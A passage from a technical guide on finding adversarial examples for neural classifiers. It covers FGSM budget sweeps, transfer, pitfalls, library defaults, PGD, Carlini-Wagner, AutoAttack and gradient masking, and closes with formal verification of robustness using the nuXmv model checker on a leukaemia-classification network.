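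The other reason is the direction of the perturbation, which finer steps do not change. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) points out that even a line search over ε may not find the least noticeable change, because it only searches along the sign vector. For a network with hidden layers, a different pattern of signs may cause a misclassification at a smaller ε.

A larger budget can also restore the correct label. Suppose that along the FGSM direction the correct class's score exceeds the highest other score by a margin of 1 − 18ε, and that a ReLU switches on at ε = 0.08 and adds 50(ε − 0.08) to the margin from there. The margin is then negative between about 0.056 and 0.094, and positive above that. A sweep in steps of 0.01 finds the misclassification at 0.06, but a sweep in steps of 0.05 misses it because the network predicts the correct label at 0.05, 0.10 and 0.15.

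Binary search over the budget can fail in the same way. It suits a solver that checks every perturbation within the budget, but FGSM tests only one point at each budget, so a correct label at 0.10 doesn't rule out a misclassification at 0.06.

Goodfellow and colleagues found long, unbroken ranges of misclassification along the FGSM direction for one image on one undefended network, so an analyst shouldn't rely on that pattern for other images or networks.

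A perturbation that works at one ε is also allowed at every larger ε, so once FGSM flips an input, that input should count as flipped at that ε and all larger ones. If each ε is scored only by its own FGSM run, the error rate can fall as ε rises, which wrongly suggests that the network becomes more robust when larger perturbations are allowed.

### A published sweep on MNIST

Chabanne, Despiegel and Guiga (2020), in *A Protection against the Extraction of Neural Network Models*, ran a sweep of this kind because they wanted to stop attackers from reconstructing a network's weights by querying it. Their defence inserts small layers that pass on their input with slight distortion, which moves the boundaries between classes but barely changes accuracy.

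To check whether the boundaries had moved, they took the first 200 images of MNIST and two versions of LeNet, a small convolutional network, with accuracies of 98.78% and 99.11%. For each image, they started at ε = 0.05 and raised it in steps of 0.05 until the original network misclassified the altered image. They then gave the altered images to the protected network. Depending on where and how they had inserted the layers, between 12% and 43% of the perturbations no longer worked. The network on which 43% failed still had an accuracy of 98.89%, 0.22 percentage points below the original.

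Recorded perturbations can stop working after a change to the network that hardly affects its accuracy. Stopping at the first success probably makes this worse, because it selects perturbations that push the input only just across the decision boundary. An analyst who wants perturbations that still work after small updates to the network can save a second one at a somewhat larger budget.

The paper gives no upper limit for ε, but a sweep on MNIST needs one. At ε = 0.5, perturbations of up to ε per pixel can turn every image into the same uniform grey picture, which no classifier can label correctly for all ten digits.

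### What the collection contains

Every record for a given input uses the same direction. Before clipping, each feature moves by +ε or −ε, or not at all if its slope is zero. Clipping then shortens or cancels some of these moves. With ε = 0.1, for example, a pixel at 0.95 that would rise to 1.05 is clipped to 1, so it moves by only 0.05.

This regularity makes the collection easy to check. A histogram of an applied perturbation should have nearly all its values at −ε, 0 and +ε, with a few in between for pixels near the limits. A wide spread of values suggests that the code added the raw gradient instead of its sign. The formula for the fast gradient sign method in the *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* also leaves out the sign function.

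Storing each image's gradient signs instead of its perturbations also saves space. An MNIST perturbation stored as 4-byte numbers takes about 3 kilobytes, so 200,000 perturbations made from 10,000 images take about 630 megabytes. The sign of the gradient for each pixel fits into two bits, so the signs for all 10,000 images take about 2 megabytes. Anyone with the signs, the original images, the budgets and the clipping limits can rebuild every perturbation.

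The sweep collects perturbations with little variety because it explores only one line from each input, however many budgets it includes. The box around the input may contain counterexamples in many other directions.

### Whether the perturbations work on other networks

A perturbation computed on one network often makes another network misclassify too, which researchers call transfer. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this with images that a maxout network had misclassified. Softmax regression gave the same wrong class as the maxout network for 54.6% of these images, and an RBF network did so for 16.0%. In the remaining cases, the second classifier either got the image right or made a different mistake. Among only the images that both classifiers got wrong, the figures are 84.6% for softmax regression and 54.3% for the RBF network. Dividing the first pair of figures by the second gives the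 share of images that the second classifier misclassified at all, which is about 65% for softmax regression and 29% for the RBF network.

The commonly quoted 84.6% measures how often two classifiers agree on a mistake. It is not a success rate, because it leaves out every image that the second classifier got right. A report on transfer should give both the agreement rate and the success rate, and exclude images that the second network misclassifies without any perturbation.

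Transfer was much higher between networks that differed only in their random seed. When Goodfellow and colleagues attacked only one member of their ensemble of twelve maxout networks, the ensemble's error rate was 87.9%, compared with 91.1% when they attacked all twelve together. They used ε = 0.25, which pushes most images well past the decision boundary. This may explain why so few perturbations failed, while up to 43% failed in the sweep by Chabanne and colleagues, who stopped at the smallest ε that worked.

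Perturbations from another network can even cause more errors than those from a network's own gradient. In the same 2014 paper, a maxout network trained on FGSM perturbations had an error rate of 17.9% on perturbations from its own gradient and 19.6% on perturbations from an ordinary maxout network. Perturbations from the specially trained network fooled the ordinary one 40.9% of the time, compared with 89.4% for perturbations from the ordinary network's own gradient. Testing a network on perturbations already collected from another is therefore a low-compute way to find counterexamples that FGSM missed when using the first network's gradient.

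### Errors that spoil a collection

Two checks catch most mistakes. The first is to include a budget of 0 in the sweep, which should produce no records because the procedure perturbs only inputs that the model already classifies correctly. The second is to reload each saved input from disk in a new session and classify it again. The model should assign each input the same wrong label that was recorded for it.

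| Error | How it shows |
|---|---|
| ε applied after normalisation, in the wrong units | The largest change, measured in the original units, differs from ε |
| Clipping limits in the wrong units | Large changes, and often misclassifications, at ε = 0 |
| Dropout left on | The same input gets different labels on repeated runs |
| Batch statistics left on | An input's label depends on the other inputs in its batch |
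| Inputs that were already misclassified | Records with a perturbation of zero |
| Perturbation lost in rounding to 8 bits | The reloaded image gets its correct label back |
| Labels that no longer hold at large ε | People can't recognise the altered inputs either |

Suppose the preprocessing subtracts 0.5 from each brightness value and divides by 0.25, which maps the range from 0 to 1 onto the range from −2 to 2. If the code adds ε = 0.1 after this step, brightness changes by only 0.025 on the original scale, and the network looks far more robust than it is. If the code also clips to the range from 0 to 1 after this step, every black pixel changes from −2 to 0, which is mid-grey. The network may then misclassify the image even when ε is 0.

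Dropout switches off randomly chosen units during training, and batch normalisation in training mode rescales each unit's values according to the other inputs in the batch. If either is active, a recorded misclassification may not recur in another run. The *FAQ* for Foolbox, a widely used attack library, lists random behaviour in the model as one reason saved examples turn out not to be misclassified. It gives a mismatch between the preprocessing in the attack and in the user's own evaluation as the more likely cause. In rare cases, tiny floating-point differences can change the label of an input very close to the decision boundary, even when the network looks deterministic.

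Inputs that the network already misclassifies inflate the success rate. If a network is right on 90% of a dataset and FGSM flips half of those inputs, the true success rate is 50%, but a count that includes the original errors gives 55%. According to its FAQ, Foolbox doesn't attack such inputs and returns them unchanged, as successes at distance 0. When an attack fails, the library reports an infinite distance. A single failure makes the average distance infinite, while each original error lowers the median. It is best to remove the original errors first and report failures separately.

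Rounding pixels to 8-bit values erases any change smaller than half a brightness level, or about 0.002 on the scale from 0 to 1. It can also make a change larger than ε. With ε = 0.01, each pixel should move by 2.55 levels, but after rounding it moves by 3, which is 0.0118. Choosing ε as a whole multiple of 1/255 avoids both problems. The image files also need a lossless format, because lossy compression alters the pixels again.

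No automatic test can determine whether the original label still applies at a large ε. One solution is to show people a random sample of the inputs altered at the largest ε, without the original labels, and ask them to classify each one. If their answers often differ from the original labels, the sweep includes values of ε that are too large.

### Software and its defaults

Several free libraries include FGSM, but their defaults differ so much that "FGSM with default settings" does not describe a particular test. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a Python library that works with several machine-learning frameworks, uses ε = 0.3, nearly ten times the 8/255 (about 0.031) used by Torchattacks, a library for PyTorch. An ε of 0.3 would be plausible for the nearly black-and-white digits of MNIST, but it is very visible on photographs.

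MindSpore, Huawei's machine-learning framework, also uses a different norm. According to *mindarmour.adv_robustness.attacks*, its general fast gradient attack has a default epsilon of 0.07 with an L2 limit, so it doesn't move every feature by the same amount.

In the current version of Foolbox, the user chooses which values of ε to try. The attack in version 2.3 instead tried up to 1,000 values between 0 and 1 and stopped at the first misclassification, as Foolbox's *Gradient-based attacks* describes. This could take ten million forward passes for 10,000 images. According to the FAQ, Foolbox multiplies ε by the width of the input range, so an ε of 0.1 changes each pixel by 25.5 levels when pixel values range from 0 to 255.

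MATLAB's 2026 release added a function for this task, *findAdversarialExamples*. It takes a lower and an upper bound for every feature, so the user does the clipping when setting the bounds.

| Software | Default budget | Norm | What to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial Robustness Toolbox | 0.3 | L∞ | It tests one budget unless the user turns on the "minimal" option |
| Foolbox (current) | None | L∞ | The step starts at the original input unless the user asks for a random start |
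| Foolbox 2.3 | Up to 1,000 values from 0 to 1 | L∞ | It stops at the first success |
| Torchattacks | 8/255 | L∞ | Images must have values from 0 to 1 |
| MindSpore | 0.07 | L2 | ε is a proportion of the data range |
| MathWorks | Set through the bounds | L∞ | The default step size suits inputs from 0 to 1 |

With the "minimal" option, the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox raises ε in steps until the attack succeeds. The default step is 0.1 and the default maximum is 0.3, so it tries at most three values, and a user who wants a useful estimate of how large a perturbation each input tolerates has to choose a smaller step. The toolbox computes the loss from the network's own predictions unless the user supplies the true labels. For correctly classified inputs, the loss is the same either way.

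The libraries return their results in different forms. *Foolbox Attacks*, the documentation of a program built on top of Foolbox, lists three outputs that are easy to confuse: "raw" examples, "clipped" examples that are certain to respect the budget, and a table of true and false values with one row per budget and one column per input. Some of the clipped examples don't change the label, so only those marked true in the table belong in a collection.

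The MathWorks function instead returns only the examples that succeed. The output can therefore be shorter than the input, so the user needs the accompanying index list to match each example to its original.

MathWorks' *Generate Untargeted and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Image Classification* applies FGSM to a photograph of a golden retriever. With a perturbation limit of one brightness level out of 255, the network labels the dog a Saluki. The page recommends a whole-number step size so that the result is a valid image. It also notes that randomness in the function may change the results between runs, so the records should include the random seed.

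For a first attempt, PyTorch's FGSM tutorial is easier to follow than a library because all the code is visible. It tests a small MNIST network at budgets from 0 to 0.3 in steps of 0.05, with 0 as the control.

### Saving memory with fault localisation

Calculating a gradient takes more memory than classifying an image, because backpropagation needs the intermediate values of every layer. FGSM can run out of memory when it processes many images at once on a large network. *Efficient Hit-Spectrum-Guided Fast Gradient Sign Method* (Rashedi and Schupp, 2025) reduces memory use by computing the gradient through only part of the network.

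They choose that part with a technique from software testing called fault localisation. A tester runs a program many times and notes which lines ran in the tests that passed and which ran in those that failed. Lines that ran mostly in failed tests are suspicious. An earlier method, DeepFault (2019), applied the idea to neural networks, with neurons in place of lines and misclassifications in place of failed tests. One of the standard formulas scores a neuron as

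suspiciousness = a_f / √((a_f + n_f)(a_f + a_s))

where a_f and a_s are the numbers of misclassified and correctly classified inputs that activate the neuron, and n_f is the number of misclassified inputs that don't. A neuron that is active on 8 of 10 misclassified inputs and on 8 correctly classified ones scores 8/√(10 × 16), or 0.63. If it were active on only 2 correctly classified inputs, it would score 0.8.

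Rashedi and Schupp cut the network off after a chosen layer and find the most suspicious neurons in that layer. They then repeatedly change the input in the direction that increases those neurons' combined output. The gradient never passes through the later layers, so the computer doesn't have to store their values. To steer the result towards a target class, they calculate the neurons' suspiciousness scores from inputs of that class alone.

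They compared the memory use of the two methods on two image networks, MobileNetV3 and SqueezeNet, with 1,000 images each. Their method needed at most 2,106 mebibytes of graphics memory and FGSM needed 6,414, but their method took about 550 seconds and FGSM about 100. On two small networks with 9,000 inputs, their method was slightly faster, taking 1.06 and 1.25 seconds compared with 1.68 and 1.77 for FGSM. With 100 inputs, their method took about a second and FGSM took 0.02 seconds. An updated version of DeepFault was much slower than their method, taking 322 and 495 seconds for the 9,000 inputs.

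The success rate depended on how many of the network's parameters were kept. When 36% of MobileNetV3's parameters were kept, the full network assigned 60.2% of the altered images to the target class, compared with 6.7% when 0.02% were kept. Keeping 41% of SqueezeNet's parameters gave a rate of 22.9%. More iterations didn't always raise the rate. On a LeNet trained on MNIST, going from one iteration to ten lowered it from 6.4% to 1.6%.

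Despite its name, the method does not produce FGSM perturbations. The published algorithm adds the raw gradient multiplied by a constant and does not limit the change to any one pixel. Rashedi and Schupp observe that some altered digits were hardly recognisable and had come to look like a 0, the target class. An analyst building a collection with a fixed limit on perturbation size would have to measure each change and check the altered image's label before including the perturbation. The comparison with FGSM covers only time and memory, not how many predictions each method changes.

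Most users who run out of memory can fix the problem more simply by processing fewer images at a time. In evaluation mode, each image's gradient is independent of the other images, so splitting 9,000 images into batches of 32 uses far less memory and gives the same perturbations, apart from tiny rounding differences. Cutting the network short is more useful when even a single input is too large for the available hardware.

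## When FGSM finds nothing: missed counterexamples and stronger attacks

If FGSM finds no counterexample, its single step may have missed one within the perturbation budget. A stronger attack may find one, and a few checks can show whether the network's gradients are misleading.

### A miss on a network with one input

Take a network with a single input feature x and a single score:

s(x) = 1 + 0.2x − 3·ReLU(x − 0.5)

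The classifier returns class A if the score is at least 0 and class B otherwise. The unaltered input is x = 0, the correct class is A, and ε = 1, so the attacker may move x anywhere between −1 and 1.

At x = 0 the ReLU's input is −0.5, so its output is zero and stays zero under small changes in x. The ReLU therefore contributes nothing to the gradient, and the slope of the score is 0.2. Raising the loss means lowering the score, so FGSM moves x down by the whole budget, to −1, where the score is 0.8 and the network still answers A. FGSM misses the counterexample in the opposite direction, at x = 1, where the ReLU is active and the score is 1 + 0.2 − 1.5 = −0.3, so the network answers B.

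Raising the budget barely helps, because the score along the FGSM direction reaches zero only at x = −5. A sweep would therefore first succeed just above ε = 5. In the other direction, the score reaches zero at about x = 0.893. An exact solver would find this value, which is the true noise tolerance. The sweep overestimates it by a factor of 5.6.

### Curvature, overshooting and saturation

The inactive ReLU is an extreme case of a curved loss, where the slope at x is a poor guide to the rest of the box. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) measured this effect on Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, with a budget of 16/256. A single step towards the least likely class reached, on average, 19% of the loss reached by a strong iterative attack on a normally trained network, but only 7% on a version trained on single-step perturbations. The second network's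 gradients were larger (0.17 against 0.10), so a flat loss can't explain the difference. Its loss curved so sharply near each image that the gradient there was a poor direction for the attack.

FGSM can also overshoot, because it moves every feature with a nonzero slope by the full ε even when the best perturbation needs a smaller change. Suppose ε = 0.1 and the score depends on the changes to two features as follows:

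s = 0.5 − 6η₁ − η₂ + 10·ReLU(η₂ − 0.02)

Both slopes are negative at the start, so FGSM raises both features by 0.1. The score rises to 0.5 − 0.6 − 0.1 + 0.8 = 0.6. Raising the first feature by 0.1 and the second by only 0.02 gives a score of −0.12, which is a misclassification.

A third cause is saturation. Multiplying all the scores for the image of a 3 (2.0, 1.0 and 0.1) by 1,000 doesn't change the label, but it brings the probability of "3" so close to 1 that a computer stores it as exactly 1 and the other probabilities as 0. Every slope of the cross-entropy loss is then zero, so FGSM returns the image unaltered.

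Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found this problem in a published CIFAR-10 defence. At ε = 0.031, the computed gradient was zero for almost every pixel. The network had 81.30% accuracy on unaltered images, and an iterative attack on the cross-entropy loss lowered it only to 79.67%. Attacks that avoid the saturated loss lowered it to about 40%. Dividing the scores by a constant before computing the loss also made attacks on the cross-entropy loss far more effective.

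### PGD with restarts

PGD recomputes the gradient as it moves, so it can change direction when the loss curves. The version with restarts works like this:

1. Pick a random starting point in the box around x.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point and move every feature by a small step α according to its sign.
3. Return any feature that has left the box to the nearest limit, and clip it to its valid range.
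4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times.
5. Start again from other random points, and record a success if any run changes the label.

Writing Π for the return to the allowed region, one step is

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α sign(∇x J(θ, xₜ, y)))

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues made this the usual test in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017). On MNIST with ε = 0.3, they took 40 or 100 steps from each of up to 20 starting points. In some experiments they set α to 2.5ε divided by the number of steps, which lets the search reach any edge of the box from any start.

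PGD solves the two-feature example. Ten steps of 0.01 from the original input take the first feature to 0.10, while the second hovers around 0.02 because its slope changes sign there.

Small steps don't help on the one-input network if PGD starts at x = 0, because it moves left to −1 and stays there. If it starts above 0.5, the ReLU is active and the slope is −2.8, so PGD moves right to x = 1. Points above 0.5 make up a quarter of the interval, so a uniform random start succeeds one time in four. Ten starts all fail with probability 0.75¹⁰, or about 5.6%, and twenty with probability 0.3%. Guessing points at random without a gradient would be much less efficient, because only 5.4% of the interval is misclassified and ten guesses would all miss 58% of the time.

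With more features, random restarts can become impractical. If finding a misclassification required each of ten independent features to start in the right quarter of its range, a random start would succeed about once in a million tries.

Mądry and colleagues found little sign of such hidden counterexamples in real networks. They ran PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. The runs ended at widely separated points, but their final losses were very similar, with no extreme outliers. Some of the perturbations pointed against the gradient at the original image, as the counterexample at x = 1 does. They acknowledge that isolated points with a much higher loss could still exist.

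### The Carlini-Wagner attack

PGD needs a budget in advance, and its usual loss can saturate. Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner addressed both problems in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), which presents attacks for the L2 and L∞ norms and for L0, the number of features changed. The L2 attack looks for the smallest perturbation that works. In its untargeted form it minimises

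‖η‖₂² + c · max(z_y − max over i ≠ y of zᵢ, 0)

where z_y is the score of the correct class and zᵢ the score of class i. The second term is the correct class's lead over its closest rival, and it drops to zero once the rival catches up.

The attack starts with an initial value of c and runs an optimiser for many steps while keeping the features in their valid range. If the result is misclassified, the attack saves it and tries a smaller c, which gives more weight to keeping the perturbation small. If not, it tries a larger c. After several rounds, it returns the smallest perturbation that worked. The 2013 L-BFGS search had the same overall structure but used cross-entropy as its loss.

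Using the lead avoids saturation because its slopes with respect to the scores stay the same however large the scores are. For the image of a 3, they are 1 for "3", −1 for "8" and 0 for "5". This matters for defensive distillation, a defence that trains a network on another network's output probabilities. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, showed that the defence had blocked earlier attacks by enlarging the scores. They modified a standard attack to shrink the scores again and made two other small changes to it. The modified attack made the network output a chosen wrong class on 96.4% of MNIST images, changing 4.7% of the pixels on average.

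Perturbations from the Carlini-Wagner L2 attack can exceed an L∞ budget. In published tables, "CW" can also refer to a different attack. Mądry and colleagues use it for PGD that maximises the Carlini-Wagner loss within a fixed L∞ box.

### AutoAttack

PGD and the Carlini-Wagner attack have settings that a user can choose badly. Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack to remove those choices. It runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts an input as robust only if all four fail.

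| Component | How it searches | Weakness it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| APGD on cross-entropy | PGD with momentum and an automatic step size | A badly chosen fixed step |
| Targeted APGD on the DLR loss | The same search, aimed at nine wrong classes in turn | Saturation of cross-entropy |
| Targeted FAB | Looks for the smallest change that crosses the boundary to each of nine classes | Dependence on the loss and on a fixed budget |
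| Square Attack | Tries random changes and keeps those that help, for up to 5,000 queries | Misleading gradients |

APGD (Auto-PGD) begins with a step of 2ε, large enough to cross the whole box. At set checkpoints, it halves the step and continues from the best point so far if fewer than 75% of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving. With 100 iterations per run, the two APGD components alone can use 1,000 gradient calculations on one input, compared with one for FGSM.

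The DLR (difference of logits ratio) loss divides the correct class's lead by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores:

DLR = −(z_y − max over i ≠ y of zᵢ) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

For the image of a 3, the ratio is −(2.0 − 1.0)/(2.0 − 0.1), or −0.53, and multiplying every score by 1,000 doesn't change it. AutoAttack uses a targeted variant of this formula.

Croce and Hein tested AutoAttack on 49 deterministic defended networks from recent papers. For all but one, it found lower accuracy than the original paper had reported, and for 13 the drop exceeded 10 percentage points. None of the attacks that make up AutoAttack was reliable by itself. One CIFAR-10 network had 89.48% accuracy under APGD on cross-entropy and 0% under APGD on the DLR loss. Another kept its full 79.28% accuracy under FAB but fell to 20.44% under Square Attack, which uses no gradients.

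AutoAttack can miss counterexamples, and "Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks", the paper that introduced it, recommends it as a minimum test. For one MNIST network, though, a formal proof guaranteed at least 93.32% accuracy under attack, and accuracy under AutoAttack was 93.96%. AutoAttack therefore missed counterexamples for at most 0.64% of the images.

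### How much FGSM misses

Mądry and colleagues ran FGSM and PGD on the same networks, so their results directly show the gap between the two attacks. The figures are accuracies, so lower values mean a more successful attack.

| Training | Dataset and ε | Unaltered | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
| On FGSM perturbations | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
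| On PGD perturbations | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |
| On PGD perturbations | MNIST, 0.3 | 98.8% | 95.6% | 89.3% |

On the PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network, FGSM lowered accuracy by 31.2 points and PGD lowered it by 41.5, so the drop from FGSM was about three quarters as large as the drop from PGD. On the MNIST network, it was only a third as large. The second row shows the collapse described earlier for networks trained on FGSM perturbations.

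On the two PGD-trained networks, attacks stronger than PGD find far fewer additional counterexamples than PGD found beyond FGSM. Croce and Hein tested models from the same paper with almost the same unperturbed accuracy, and AutoAttack reduced accuracy to 44.04% on CIFAR-10 and 88.50% on MNIST. Ordinary PGD could therefore find most of the counterexamples that FGSM missed.

A much smaller change to FGSM can also find many counterexamples that it misses. Tramèr and colleagues first moved every pixel up or down at random by half the budget, then used the other half for a single gradient step from the new point. On their Inception v3 network trained on single-step perturbations, this raised the error rate from 26.6% to 64.8%, again at a budget of 16/256. Two gradient steps without the random move gave 58.3%, so for this network a random move was a better first step than following the gradient.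 The random move also helped on the normally trained version, raising the error rate from 69.6% to 80.0%. The method still needs only one gradient calculation, so it is a quick first check on a failed FGSM run.

An iterative attack isn't automatically stronger than FGSM. De Alfaro (2018), in *Neural Networks with Structural Resistance to Adversarial Attacks*, attacked ordinary ReLU networks on MNIST with ε = 0.3. FGSM reduced accuracy to 1.98%, and ten smaller sign steps reduced it to 0.06%, but the paper's version of PGD reduced it only to 67.40%, even with 100 steps and 20 restarts. That version followed the gradient itself rather than its sign, with step sizes set by the AdaDelta optimiser, so it mostly changed the pixels with the steepest slopes. Unlike the other figures, the PGD figure comes from one network and half the test set, but these differences can't plausibly explain so large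 a gap. The same PGD left accuracy at 93.32% on the paper's proposed type of network, which is weak evidence of robustness because the attack also performed poorly on an undefended network.

### The standard leaderboard

Because results depend so much on the attack, researchers compare defences on a shared leaderboard, RobustBench. It ranks more than 120 image classifiers, with AutoAttack as the standard test (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, *RobustBench*, 2020). It also lists each defence's best known accuracy, in case another attack finds counterexamples that AutoAttack missed (*Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles*, 2022).

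RobustBench was still the most widely used benchmark of its kind in July 2026, according to *VanillaBench* (2026), which compares robust networks with ordinary ones. On unaltered images, the newest robust models are closer to ordinary networks in accuracy than early ones were, but a substantial gap remains, especially on CIFAR-100, the 100-class version of CIFAR. PGD remains common outside the leaderboard, and *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) calls it the standard benchmark attack for defences.

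### Gradient masking and the case of SAP

A defence can make gradient attacks fail without removing the counterexamples. Researchers call this gradient masking. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018 and found that seven relied on gradient masking. Its attacks broke six of those seven completely and the other partially.

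*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* describes three ways a defence can deprive attacks such as FGSM of a useful gradient. Some defences include an operation with no useful derivative, such as rounding. Others add randomness, so each gradient calculation gives a different result. A third group puts the input through a long chain of calculations, in which the gradient shrinks to almost nothing or becomes extremely large.

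Stochastic activation pruning (SAP), which Guneet Dhillon and colleagues proposed in 2018, is of the random kind. Each time the network classifies an input, SAP switches off some neurons in each layer at random and scales up the rest to compensate. Neurons with larger outputs are more likely to stay on. In a layer of four neurons with outputs of 4, 3, 2 and 1, SAP draws a neuron at random four times, with probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 on each draw, and keeps every neuron drawn at least once. The first neuron stays on with probability 1 − 0.6⁴, or 0.87, and the last with probability 0.34.

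The original tests of SAP used only a single gradient step. Athalye and colleagues objected that a gradient from one random draw is a poor estimate for a network that draws again on every run. They averaged ten gradients at each step of an iterative attack and reported that this reduced the network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0% at ε = 0.031.

Dhillon and Carlini (2020) explain in *Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning* that Carlini's reimplementation for that attack had left out a part of the defence, which averages the network's output over many runs. Against the correct version, the attack reached its target class less than half the time, even with over 10,000 iterations.

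Dhillon and Carlini then looked for signs of masking. Perturbations computed on the same network without SAP reached their target 70% of the time when applied to the network with SAP. This attack outperformed one that used the defended network's gradients, so those gradients were probably misleading.

They therefore combined the two approaches by running the input through the network with SAP switched on at each step, but computing the gradient as if SAP were absent. This reduced accuracy to 0.1% at the same ε. SAP had made counterexamples harder to find, but almost every image still had one. This way of computing the gradient, called backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), also works on defences that include rounding, because the attacker can replace the rounding with a smooth function when computing the gradient.

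### Checking a reported FGSM failure

Athalye and colleagues list five signs of masked gradients, and most of the questions below are based on them. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) warn in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that some masked networks show none of the five. Good answers therefore don't prove that a network is robust, though a bad answer is a reason to distrust the result.

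1. Does a larger ε reach 100% error? On images it should by ε = 0.5, the budget at which every image can become the same grey. Mądry and colleagues cite a paper that reported 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7 after testing only with FGSM, which a competent attack would have made impossible. The analyst should run this check with an iterative attack, since FGSM's error rate can stall below 100% even on an undefended network.

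2. Does an iterative attack do better? If PGD finds counterexamples where FGSM found none, the FGSM result was a miss. If PGD does worse than FGSM, it may be stuck or badly configured, as in de Alfaro's experiment. A report should state the number of steps, the step size and the number of restarts, and show that increasing them no longer changes the result.

3. Does a gradient-free attack do better? Random sampling, Square Attack and perturbations from another network don't use the target's gradient. If any of them succeeds where PGD fails, the gradient is probably misleading. This can happen even to a network with real robustness. The PGD-trained MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues seemed to withstand L2 perturbations large enough to change what digit a person would see, until an attack that used only the network's answers revealed many more errors.

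4. Is the gradient usable at all? The analyst can count how many of its entries are exactly zero and compute it twice for the same input. Mostly zero entries suggest saturation, which the Carlini-Wagner or DLR loss may fix. Two different gradients mean that the network is random, so the attack should average over many draws.

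## Finding the same inputs with a model checker or exact solver

If FGSM fails to find a counterexample, a stronger attack can still find one, but no attack can prove that none exists. A model checker or another complete solver can prove this for a given range of perturbations, because it accounts for every perturbation in that range.

### Describing a trained network to a model checker

The user gives a model checker a set of states, rules for moving between them, and a property that should hold in every state the system can reach. The checker searches the states, and if it finds one that violates the property, it prints the path that led there.

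A network's weights and biases are fixed after training, so the user writes them into the model as constants, along with the formulas for the layers. The input x is also a constant, so only the noise varies. The user gives each feature a range of noise, and the checker has to consider every value in that range. The property to check is "the output equals the true label". If it fails, the checker returns the noise values that caused the failure as a counterexample.

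FANNet, the method behind the leukaemia study mentioned earlier, uses a model checker called nuXmv, which handles both whole numbers and real numbers. Naseer and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. Translate the network into nuXmv's language and run the model without noise on every test input. Keep the inputs whose output matches the true label.
2. Take one of these inputs and choose a large noise range. The noise on each feature is a percentage of that feature's own value.
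3. Ask nuXmv whether the output equals the true label for every noise vector in the range. If it returns a counterexample, reduce the range and ask again.
4. Stop when nuXmv proves the property. The range at that point is the input's noise tolerance. Do the same for the other inputs, and take the lowest result as the tolerance of the dataset.
5. To collect more counterexamples, go back to a range where the property failed and weaken the property to "the output equals the true label, or this noise vector is already on the list". Any counterexample to the weaker property is new. Add it to the list and repeat.

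In step 1, it helps to compare the model's labels with the original network's labels as well as the true ones. If the model and the network differ, the translation contains a mistake, whereas a difference from the true label may only mean that the network is wrong.

The four-feature linear classifier from the earlier example shows how the last step works. With noise in whole percentages, no noise vector within ±18% changes the classifier's answer. Within ±19%, exactly one of the 39⁴ (2,313,441) noise vectors causes a misclassification. The checker finds it with the first query and proves with the second that there are no others. Within ±20%, 69 of the 2,825,761 vectors cause a misclassification, and the checker can list them all in 69 queries, plus one to prove that the list is complete. FGSM would give one perturbation at each of these budgets.

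### The leukaemia study

The leukaemia data contain 7,129 genetic attributes for each patient, with 38 patients in the training set and 34 in the test set. Naseer and colleagues selected the five most informative genes and trained a network with 20 hidden neurons to distinguish acute lymphoblastic leukaemia (ALL) from acute myeloid leukaemia (AML). The network classified every training sample and 32 of the test samples correctly.

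The proven tolerance of ±11% applies to those 32 samples. A follow-up by Naseer, Hasan and Shafique (2023), *Scaling Model Checking for DNN Analysis via State-Space Reduction and Input Segmentation*, lists each sample's results at larger ranges. Three samples had a counterexample at ±20%, five at ±30% and eight at ±40%. The other 24 kept their label at ±40%, so a few samples close to the boundary between the two classes determine the ±11% tolerance.

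The network was more likely to misclassify AML samples than ALL samples. Naseer and colleagues attribute this to the imbalance in the training data, about 70% of which were ALL. That explanation is plausible, but with one network and 32 samples it remains a guess. Testing it would require a measure of bias and a comparison with balanced training data.

They also looked at the noise on each gene separately. None of the counterexamples they collected had positive noise on the fifth input, which suggested that measurements of this gene could be too high without causing a misclassification. On the second input, more counterexamples had positive noise than negative.

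### What the proof of ±11% covers

The proof covers only noise in whole-number percentages, so it includes a change of +10% or +11% to a gene's value but not +10.5%. A ReLU network could classify an input correctly at every whole percentage and still misclassify it between 10.2% and 10.8%. Nothing in the study suggests that this network does so, but the proof doesn't rule it out. "Robust to 11% noise" is therefore a stronger claim than the one nuXmv proved.

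Using whole percentages also limits the precision of the measured tolerance. For the linear classifier above, the exact tolerance is 0.7/0.037, or about 18.9%, but the whole-number search reports 18%. This loss of precision is more serious for sensitive networks. The 2023 follow-up also examined a network that predicts heart disease and found only that its tolerance was below 1%.

The noise is restricted so that the number of cases is finite. A range of ±11% has 23 whole-number levels, so five inputs have 23⁵, or 6,436,343, noise vectors. Trying them all on 32 samples takes about 206 million runs of a network with 20 hidden neurons, which an ordinary computer can manage. When Naseer and colleagues compared FANNet with exhaustive testing in MATLAB on this network, exhaustive testing was much faster over the ranges they tried, although its time and memory use grew more quickly.

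An image has too many possible cases to list. With only three noise levels per pixel, a 784-pixel MNIST image has about 10³⁷⁴ versions, as calculated earlier.

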